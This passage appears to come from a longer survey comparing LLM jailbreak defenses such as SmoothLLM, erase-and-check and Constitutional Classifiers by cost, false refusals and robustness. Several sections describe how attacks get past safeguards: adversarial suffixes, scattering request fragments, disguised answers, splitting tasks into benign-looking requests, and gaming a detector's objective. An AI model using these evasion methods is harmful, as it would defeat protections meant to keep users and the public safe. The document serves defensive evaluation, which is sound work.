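With N = 10, SmoothLLM has the chatbot generate up to ten full answers to each prompt and runs a judge on every answer. If a typical answer has 500 tokens, the chatbot generates up to 5,000 tokens to return 500. Judging takes almost no compute if the judge only searches for refusal phrases, but a judge that can detect harm is usually another language model, which has to process all the answers.

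An operator could save some of this work by running the copies one after another and stopping once the vote is decided. With ten copies, five harmless answers or six jailbreaks decide it, so the system could sometimes stop about halfway. But the user would then wait for at least five answers in a row. RA-LLM saves much more because it uses only the first ten tokens of each copy's answer. Its 20 copies add 200 tokens to a 500-token answer, although the model still has to read the prompt 21 times.

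Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. For each new token, a graphics processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. One fetch can serve ten copies at once, so ten answers take little longer than one if the processor has spare capacity. A busy service has little spare capacity because the operator already fills each batch with prompts from different users. Ten copies of one prompt take up ten places in the batch, so the same hardware may serve only about a tenth as many people.

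SmoothLLM also prevents the model from reusing earlier computation. Many services store the model's internal results for the earlier part of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it again with each new message. SmoothLLM makes random changes throughout the text, so the stored results no longer apply and the model has to process every copy from the beginning.

Running the copies in parallel can't restore streaming, the word-by-word display that lets people start reading immediately. SmoothLLM can't choose an answer to show until the judge has marked enough complete answers to settle the vote. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, so the user waits at least that long for the first words, which could appear in under a second without the defense.

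### The published timings

Robey and colleagues timed SmoothLLM with two to ten copies of each prompt. With swap perturbations, going from two copies to ten raised the time per prompt from 3.66 to 4.21 seconds (15 percent) for Vicuna on an A100 graphics processor, and from 3.30 to 4.36 seconds (32 percent) for Llama 2 on a slower A6000. One would expect such small increases for five times as many copies if the copies ran in batches.

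The table of timings omits the length of the answers and the time for an undefended model, but the hardware limits how long the answers could be. At the usual 16-bit precision, the A6000 has to read about 13.5 gigabytes of weights for each token Llama 2 generates, and its memory delivers at most 768 gigabytes per second. An answer generated in 3.3 seconds could therefore have at most 188 tokens, or about 140 words. The actual answers were probably shorter. A long explanation or a computer program would take several times as long to generate.

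In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured a much longer time on an older processor, the V100. SmoothLLM took 18.0 seconds per prompt, while a single answer from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna took 5.6 seconds. The real slowdown is probably more than threefold, because SmoothLLM used only half as much memory as Vicuna in this test and so seems to have run on a smaller, faster model.

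### Does the attacker pay more?

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, which takes roughly 90 minutes on an A100 or two hours on an A6000. SmoothLLM typically makes no more than 20 queries to defend against it. They estimate that the attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more queries than the defense and several thousand times as long.

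The ratios in their own data are smaller. GCG makes 25,600 times as many queries as SmoothLLM with ten copies, a little over four orders of magnitude. Two hours is about 1,650 times as long as 4.36 seconds.

These ratios are still large, but they compare one attack with one defended prompt. The attacker searches once for each suffix, while the defender makes extra queries for every prompt from every user. With N = 10, SmoothLLM makes nine extra queries per prompt, so after about 28,000 prompts the defender has made more extra queries than the attacker made to find the suffix. A service that receives a million prompts a day would make nine million extra queries, enough for 35 GCG searches. Attackers can also share a suffix or reuse it for other requests, and renting a graphics processor for two hours costs very little.

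The comparison is even less favorable to the defender when the attack needs few queries. PAIR needs an average of 34 queries to succeed against undefended Vicuna. If an attacker sent 34 prompts to a chatbot protected by SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt, the operator would have to generate up to 340 answers.

### Counting the checks in erase-and-check

The cost of erase-and-check depends on where the defender assumes that an attacker can add text. In suffix mode, the filter checks the full prompt and up to d shortened versions, so d = 20 means at most 21 checks. In insertion mode, a prompt of n tokens, with n at least d, needs

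1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2

checks, one for the full prompt and one for each block of up to d consecutive tokens. In infusion mode, the number is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

because the filter has to check the prompt without every possible set of up to d tokens.

| Mode | Tokens in the prompt | Maximum erase length d | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Any number above 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Insertion, one block | 35 | 20 | 511 |
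| Insertion, one block | 1,000 | 20 | 19,811 |
| Infusion | 30 | 6 | 768,212 |

Erase-and-check stops as soon as the filter flags a text, so a harmful prompt may need only a few checks. A harmless prompt needs all of them unless the filter wrongly flags a text. Most of the extra computation is therefore spent on ordinary users' prompts.

Kumar and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation. They timed it on safe prompts with the DistilBERT filter and one A100. Insertion mode with d = 20 took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Infusion mode took 0.32 seconds when it erased up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

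Those prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt needs 106 checks both in insertion mode and in infusion mode with two tokens, which explains why these two times are so similar. Both work out to about 3 milliseconds per check. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take about a minute in insertion mode, and a 30-token prompt would take more than half an hour in infusion mode with six tokens. The estimate for the 1,000-token prompt is too low, because longer texts take longer to process and DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the defender would have to split the text. More processors could shorten the wait, because no check depends on the result of another, but the total computation would stay the same.

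In suffix mode, a small filter adds little delay or computation. At 3 milliseconds each, 21 checks take about 0.06 seconds. Kumar and colleagues found DistilBERT up to 20 times faster than the Llama 2 filter in this mode and up to 40 times faster in insertion mode. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 7 billion in a small chatbot. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 21 readings by DistilBERT take about a fifth as much arithmetic as one reading by the chatbot, which needs still more to write its answer. The operator could also let the chatbot start writing during the checks and hold back its answer until they finish.

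Robey and colleagues call the method "intractable" for most attacks because the computation it needs grows with the length of the prompt. That objection applies to the insertion and infusion modes. In suffix mode, a longer prompt makes each check slower, but the number of checks stays at 21. The smoothed filters that Chen and colleagues certified may need about 100,000 checks even for a short prompt.

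The uncertified shortcuts save little time in suffix mode, where RandEC took just under 0.03 seconds per prompt. GreedyEC saves much more if attackers may scatter their tokens through the prompt. For a 30-token prompt, nine rounds take 235 checks instead of 768,212. Kumar and colleagues measured less than 0.06 seconds per prompt for GreedyEC.

### Lost accuracy

Erase-and-check either rejects a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it doesn't affect the quality of the answers. SmoothLLM does affect it, because it answers altered prompts. Robey and colleagues measured the loss with PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. Each question has two answer choices, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table shows accuracy in percent with 5 percent of characters altered.

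| Copies | Llama 2, swap | Llama 2, patch | Vicuna, swap | Vicuna, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| N = 2 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| N = 10 | 62.1 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| N = 20 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 71.9 |

The paper's main text gives the results for patches with 20 copies, where Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent, a loss of about a quarter of its lead over guessing. Swaps stopped GCG better than patches did, but with 20 copies they reduced Llama 2's original lead by nearly half.

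With only two copies, Llama 2 did little better than guessing. This weakens the case for the smallest version of SmoothLLM, which needs just one extra query. The tie rule probably explains part of the poor result. If one of the two garbled copies produces an apology or a confused reply that contains a refusal phrase, the vote is a tie, and the user receives that reply. The same rule makes two copies effective against attacks. With 20 copies, a few such replies lose the vote, but running them takes more computation.

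The undefended models had little accuracy to lose on two other tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, where Robey and colleagues describe the losses as particularly small. Without a defense, Llama 2 scored 33.8 percent on OpenBookQA, where guessing among four answers scores 25. With swaps at the same noise level, it scored between 22.8 and 24.8. On ToxiGen, where the model judges whether a statement is toxic, it scored 51.6 percent without a defense, about the same as guessing.

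Answering the original prompt instead of an altered copy avoids the damage that altering does to the answer. RA-LLM does this, as does the SmoothLLM variant with a raised vote threshold. That variant lost no accuracy on instruction following, but its rule is unsafe as printed. The model must generate one more answer, and these defenses still wrongly refuse some requests.

### False alarms among 10,000 harmless prompts

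Zizzo and colleagues at IBM Research tested 15 guardrails, which are defenses that screen a chatbot's prompts or answers from outside the model. They treated SmoothLLM as a detector and counted a prompt as flagged if the reply contained a refusal phrase. On their main test set of 1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless prompts, SmoothLLM flagged 74.5% of the malicious prompts (its recall), and 49.0% of the prompts it flagged were malicious (its precision).

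Another test used 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts from collections that the team had not used to train its classifiers. The malicious prompts included role-play jailbreaks from public websites. On this set, SmoothLLM's recall fell to 0.559 and its precision to 0.096, so more than nine in ten of the prompts it flagged were harmless. The table compares SmoothLLM with some of the other guardrails, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

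| Defense | Malicious prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 55.9% | 19% | 17.98 |
| Vicuna's own refusals | 45.7% | 9% | 5.57 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.3% | 15% | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7% | 2% | 0.14 |
| BERT | 74.7% | 3% | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 3% | 0.02 |

SmoothLLM caught about 38 more malicious prompts than Vicuna's own refusals did, but it also flagged nearly 1,100 more harmless ones. Part of this difference may come from the smaller model that SmoothLLM seems to have used. The phrase list also inflates the false alarms, because any answer that contains "As an" counts as a refusal.

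Precision was low partly because few of the prompts were malicious, and malicious prompts could well be even rarer in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 were malicious and the other rates stayed the same, only about one in 340 flagged prompts would be malicious.

The false alarms were especially common in two collections. BoolQ consists of ordinary yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine, and XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Zizzo and colleagues point out that the tests in the original SmoothLLM paper did not reveal this weakness.

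BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, did better than SmoothLLM on both measures and took about a thousandth of the time. The team had trained both on other collections of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. However, no attacker tried to fool these classifiers, and adaptive searches have beaten similar ones. The results therefore show that the classifiers are better than SmoothLLM at recognizing existing attacks, which is all the test measured for either defense.

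### Nine attacks on Llama 3

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared nine guardrails, four of them in two versions each, on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. SmoothLLM swapped 10 percent of the characters. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent. GuardReasoner, which had the lowest average rate, is a language model that reasons step by step about whether a prompt is harmful before classifying it.

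| Attack | Method | No defense | SmoothLLM | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | Jailbreaks collected from the web | 7.8 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | Adversarial suffixes | 13.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | Handwritten jailbreaks refined by a program | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | Repeated rewording by a language model | 13.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Variations on handwritten templates | 49.0 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
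| DrAttack | Splitting a request into innocuous parts | 10.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| MultiJail | Requests in Bengali | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| ActorAttack | A conversation over several messages | 22.7 | 89.3 | 14.3 |
| X-Teaming | An adaptive conversation run by several models | 91.0 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Average | | 23.7 | 30.3 | 13.5 |

With SmoothLLM, the average attack success rate was 30.3 percent, the highest of all the guardrails and higher than with no defense. The whole increase over no defense comes from ActorAttack. Without it, the averages are 23.0 percent with SmoothLLM and 23.8 percent with no defense.

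The ActorAttack result looks like a scoring problem. The paper also reports how often each guardrail classified an attack as safe, and for SmoothLLM against ActorAttack this figure is the same 89.3 percent. If both figures were right, every prompt that got past the vote would have drawn an answer with the highest harm score, but without a defense the same prompts did so only 22.7 percent of the time. A fairer reading is that SmoothLLM stopped most GCG attacks and made little difference to the others.

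Wang and colleagues report milder results for delay than Zizzo and colleagues. They measured only the time each guardrail added, on newer H800 processors, and rescaled the results so that the fastest guardrail scored 1 and the slowest 0. SmoothLLM scored 0.82. It also used almost no extra memory, because it reuses the chatbot instead of loading another model. Neither measure includes the computation used to generate the additional answers.

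The false-alarm test used 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, from a collection called OR-Bench. The worst guardrail rejected 22.1 percent of them. SmoothLLM's rescaled score for false alarms was 0.49, which means it rejected at least 11 percent.

A ranking that averaged five scores placed SmoothLLM twelfth of 13. The version of GuardReasoner that stopped the most attacks came last, because three of the five scores are for delay, memory and false alarms. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first even though it classified 60 percent of the attacks as safe. An operator who cared more about security or had plenty of memory would rank the defenses differently.

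### Detecting a jailbreak from the first five tokens

A chatbot already produces some evidence of an attack when it begins an ordinary answer. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) detect jailbreaks from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*). One or two candidates for the first token usually have nearly all the probability when the prompt is harmless, but the probability tends to be spread over more candidates after a jailbreak.

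The SPD detector records the 50 most likely candidates at each of the first five positions in the answer. A support vector machine, a standard and very fast classifier, uses the resulting 250 numbers to label the prompt "attacked" or "benign". If the label is "attacked", the system withholds the answer. The name refers to a single pass, but a chatbot normally needs a separate pass for each of the five tokens. It would run those passes anyway, so the detector adds hardly any computation. Users would wait for only five tokens before the answer could start to appear, compared with ten complete answers under SmoothLLM.

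For Llama 2, Candogan and colleagues trained the detector on 200 successful attacks, half from GCG and half from AutoDAN, and 400 harmless inputs. They tested it on another 1,100 attacks of the same two kinds and 2,400 harmless inputs. They report high detection rates with few false alarms on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, and call the method promising for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where only some of the models' probabilities are available.

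The test favors the detector because it was trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. The harmless inputs were ordinary instructions and questions, without the dangerous-sounding ones that caused so many false alarms for SmoothLLM. SPD also has no certificate. An attacker with access to the model could include the detector's output in the search objective and look for prompts that make the model begin a harmful answer with as much confidence as a harmless one.

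## Why are these defenses absent from deployed systems?

The computation SmoothLLM requires is probably enough to explain why large chatbot services don't run it on every request. Erase-and-check in suffix mode needs little computation, so it is apparently absent for other reasons. More likely, its guarantee doesn't cover the attacks developers worry about most, and it refuses too many harmless prompts. These explanations are all inferences, because the main text of Anthropic's two papers on its own safeguards discusses neither method.

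### What developers say they run

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then add separate systems that monitor its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two stages of protection against use in cyberattacks. First, a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second classifier, which is a separate language model, then examines the flagged exchange, and the two scores together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model answers the blocked request. The description includes no randomly altered copies of the prompt, votes or deleted tokens. The next version, Fable 5.2, also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

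There is less evidence about other companies. Zizzo and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Meta's Llama Guard as classifiers. In NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit from NVIDIA, a language model checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. None of these short descriptions includes smoothing or erasing. But they cover single products, some in versions from 2024, and leave out Google's chatbots, so they aren't enough to show that these companies use no such method.

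The absence of these defenses from public documents is weak evidence that deployed systems don't use them, since publishing a safeguard helps attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge leaving out some details of Anthropic's system to keep it secure.

Anthropic's paper describes a method distantly related to smoothing. To train its classifiers, Anthropic paraphrases and translates the examples and disguises them with known jailbreak techniques. SemanticSmooth rewrites each prompt ten times when a user sends it, while Anthropic does the rewriting once, during training. More kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust.

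### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is permitted and forbidden. One classifier screens prompts, and another estimates after every token whether the answer is becoming harmful, so the chatbot can stream its answer and stop partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. They estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which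 made it unusable.

A later version used smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. It added 23.7 percent to the estimated cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. However, human attackers spent their thousands of hours testing the earlier prototype rather than this cheaper version.

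With ten copies, SmoothLLM adds 900 percent to the text the chatbot generates, which is 38 times the overhead of these classifiers. Even two copies would add 100 percent. The two defenses aren't fully comparable, since the classifiers cover a narrow set of topics and SmoothLLM is meant to stop any harmful answer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to make the classifiers harder to fool while using less computation. They replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but took more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that selects which exchanges need the full check. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which reuses numbers that the chatbot has already computed. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe therefore takes about 20,000 times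 less arithmetic per token than even a small separate language model.

The table compares the four systems. A serious break is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Serious breaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
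| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the earlier safeguards' cost, so if the earlier design added about 23.7 percent to the chatbot's cost, the new one adds a little under 1 percent. The 0.05 percent refusal rate, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

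The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious break, but no universal jailbreak. At the earlier design's rate, about three or four serious breaks would be expected. If breaks occurred independently at that rate, attackers would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time.

### Was the computation too expensive?

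Cunningham and colleagues give the best evidence that overhead matters. They write that their first system's overhead of about 23 percent and its refusal rate "limited the deployment viability" of the system. A company that considers 23 percent a problem is unlikely to accept 900 percent. Sharma and colleagues also require safeguards to preserve streaming and produce the first word quickly, which SmoothLLM can't do.

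Researchers outside Anthropic have directly criticized the computation and delay these defenses add. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which introduces a competing defense based on compressing prompts, argues that making 10 or 20 variations of each query makes SmoothLLM and erase-and-check less practical in production. It reports added delays of 0.5 seconds for SmoothLLM and 0.88 seconds for erase-and-check when the variations run in parallel, compared with 0.025 seconds for its own method. Zizzo and colleagues say SmoothLLM's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires, and conclude that a tenfold increase "may thus not be a feasible solution" when much lighter defenses exist. They work at IBM, which makes its own guardrail model, Granite Guardian, but their comment assesses published methods and does not explain why IBM chose its product's design.

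Cost could still deter developers who already pay for models that reason at length before answering, because SmoothLLM requires the model to reason again for every copy of the prompt. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, a task that takes 100,000 tokens costs $4, and ten copies would cost $40. Unlike long reasoning, which tends to improve the answer, SmoothLLM also tends to make it worse.

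*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with two small models working as agents, which can use tools as well as answer. Reasoning before the answer made up about 45 percent of Qwen3.5-4B's tokens. The harmless and harmful prompts came from XSTest, and none contained a jailbreak. The quality score is the average of three ratings of the answers to harmless questions.

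| Model and defense | Seconds per response | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 72 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 76 |
| Qwen3.5, erase-and-check | 86 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 75 |
| Qwen3.5, SmoothLLM | 825 | 10.0% | 11.5% | 60 |
| Llama 3.1, none | 14 | 8.0% | 2.5% | 76 |
| Llama 3.1, erase-and-check | 19 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1, SmoothLLM | 59 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 67 |

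SmoothLLM made the reasoning model take 11 times as long to respond. It also tripled the share of plainly harmful requests that each model answered, perhaps because typos hid the words that would have made the model refuse. An operator might reject SmoothLLM because of that increase even if the defense required no extra computation.

### Erase-and-check can be almost free

Running time is a much weaker explanation for the absence of erase-and-check. It added 14 seconds to Qwen3.5's response time and 5 or 6 seconds to Llama 3.1's, and a small filter such as DistilBERT reduces the delay further in suffix mode.

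Suffix mode may not even need separate runs. Most language models process text from left to right, so the model's internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point. Every shortened prompt in suffix mode is simply the beginning of the full prompt. A filter built on such a model could therefore score all 21 versions in one pass. (DistilBERT can't do this, because it uses the words on both sides of each token.)

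Anthropic's first output classifier scores an answer after each token and stops it if any score is too high. If a prompt classifier applied a similar rule and flagged the plain request, no suffix could undo the flag, because the score at the end of the request doesn't depend on what follows. This guarantee would hold for suffixes of any length, unless the added characters merged with the last token of the request. A developer that already runs a language model as a prompt classifier could get this guarantee with little extra computation, so something other than computation must make it unattractive.

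However, the broader modes and the smoothed filters that Chen and colleagues certified need so many checks that cost alone would keep them out of a large service.

### The attacks that get through

The guarantee would not have stopped the attacks that beat Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking text for the model to reassemble. In the other, the model disguises its answer, for example by using harmless names for dangerous chemicals. Neither leaves a plain harmful request that the defender can recover by deleting a few tokens. These attacks can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent.

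According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the firm Trajectory Labs got around the model's safeguards in a similar way, by splitting cybersecurity tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions, it obtained a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. A filter that checks one prompt at a time would find no harmful request in such a session, even if it also checked versions of each prompt with parts deleted.

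Adversarial suffixes also look less urgent than they did in 2023. In tests by Mia and colleagues, GCG never succeeded against undefended Llama 3.1, while AutoDAN succeeded 76 percent of the time without a defense, 46 percent with erase-and-check, and 48 percent with SmoothLLM. Suffixes can still work, since the stronger search by Chen and colleagues succeeded against undefended Llama 3 on every request. But a developer whose main problem is fluent or scattered attacks gains little from a certificate against suffixes.

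Anthropic's output classifier checks the model's answer for harmful content, so it doesn't need to detect how the attacker disguised the prompt. Sharma and colleagues write that it mitigates many common universal jailbreaks, including GCG.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

False alarms are the other serious problem for erase-and-check. Even with DistilBERT in suffix mode, it rejected 2 percent of short safe prompts, 40 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest classifiers. On Llama 3.1, it refused nearly half of the harmless XSTest questions. XSTest is deliberately hard, and Anthropic's classifiers cover fewer topics, so the gap in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

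When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to an older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. A company trying to reduce false alarms has little reason to adopt a rule that rejects a prompt if any shortened version looks harmful.

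Academic researchers often give less weight to computing costs and false refusals than an operator would. Wang and colleagues note that guardrail evaluations focus on how many attacks the guardrails stop and frequently overlook both problems.

### Classifiers can learn from new attacks

Developers can also improve a trained classifier after someone breaks it. In 2026, a jailbreak technique prompted the United States to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). SmoothLLM has few settings to adjust in response to a new attack. Making more copies would require more computation, and adding more noise would damage the answers. Developers can retrain the filter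 inside erase-and-check, but the improvement then comes from the classifier, not the deletions.

For erase-and-check, this probably matters more than cost. For SmoothLLM, either the cost or the loss of quality is reason enough not to use it on ordinary traffic, so it's hard to say which would have been the deciding factor.

### Could operators reserve the checks for risky requests?

Supporters of certified defenses can point out that classifiers have no guarantee and have repeatedly failed. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's earlier design, after an average of 27 hours of work. Experts outside the bounty program also found some for the version with two classifiers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and that preventing them completely is probably impossible. Its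 stated goal is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

An operator can have both a classifier and a certificate, because erase-and-check can use the classifier as its filter. The operator could also run the extra checks only on suspicious traffic. Developers already use the classifiers that take more compute selectively. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology. Neither company's second stage, as described, uses smoothing or erasing.

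Running SmoothLLM with ten copies on only 5.5 percent of traffic would add about 50 percent to the total text generated, assuming those answers were of average length. That is still twice the overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers. Suffix-mode erase-and-check on the same traffic would average 1.2 filter runs per request, even if every shortened prompt needed its own run.

Applying the certified check to only some prompts can undermine the guarantee, however. If an attacker's suffix also gets past the first stage, the prompt never reaches the certified check. The guarantee would hold only if the attacker's added text couldn't affect which prompts are checked. An operator could ensure this by checking every prompt from certain accounts, or every prompt sent to a model with access to dangerous tools.

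These defenses could also be used on models that people run on their own computers. Pratap and colleagues point out that such models lack the moderation and abuse detection of a commercial service, and that any jailbreak defense they have is usually a wrapper around the prompt. A single user may have computing power to spare but still have reason to choose a simpler defense. Across nine attacks on Llama 3.1, Mia and colleagues found an average success rate of 34 percent without a defense, 21 percent with erase-and-check and 20 percent with SmoothLLM. Self-Reminder, which adds an instruction to behave responsibly, lowered it to 6 percent with almost no delay, although the model then refused 22 percent of the harmless XSTest questions.
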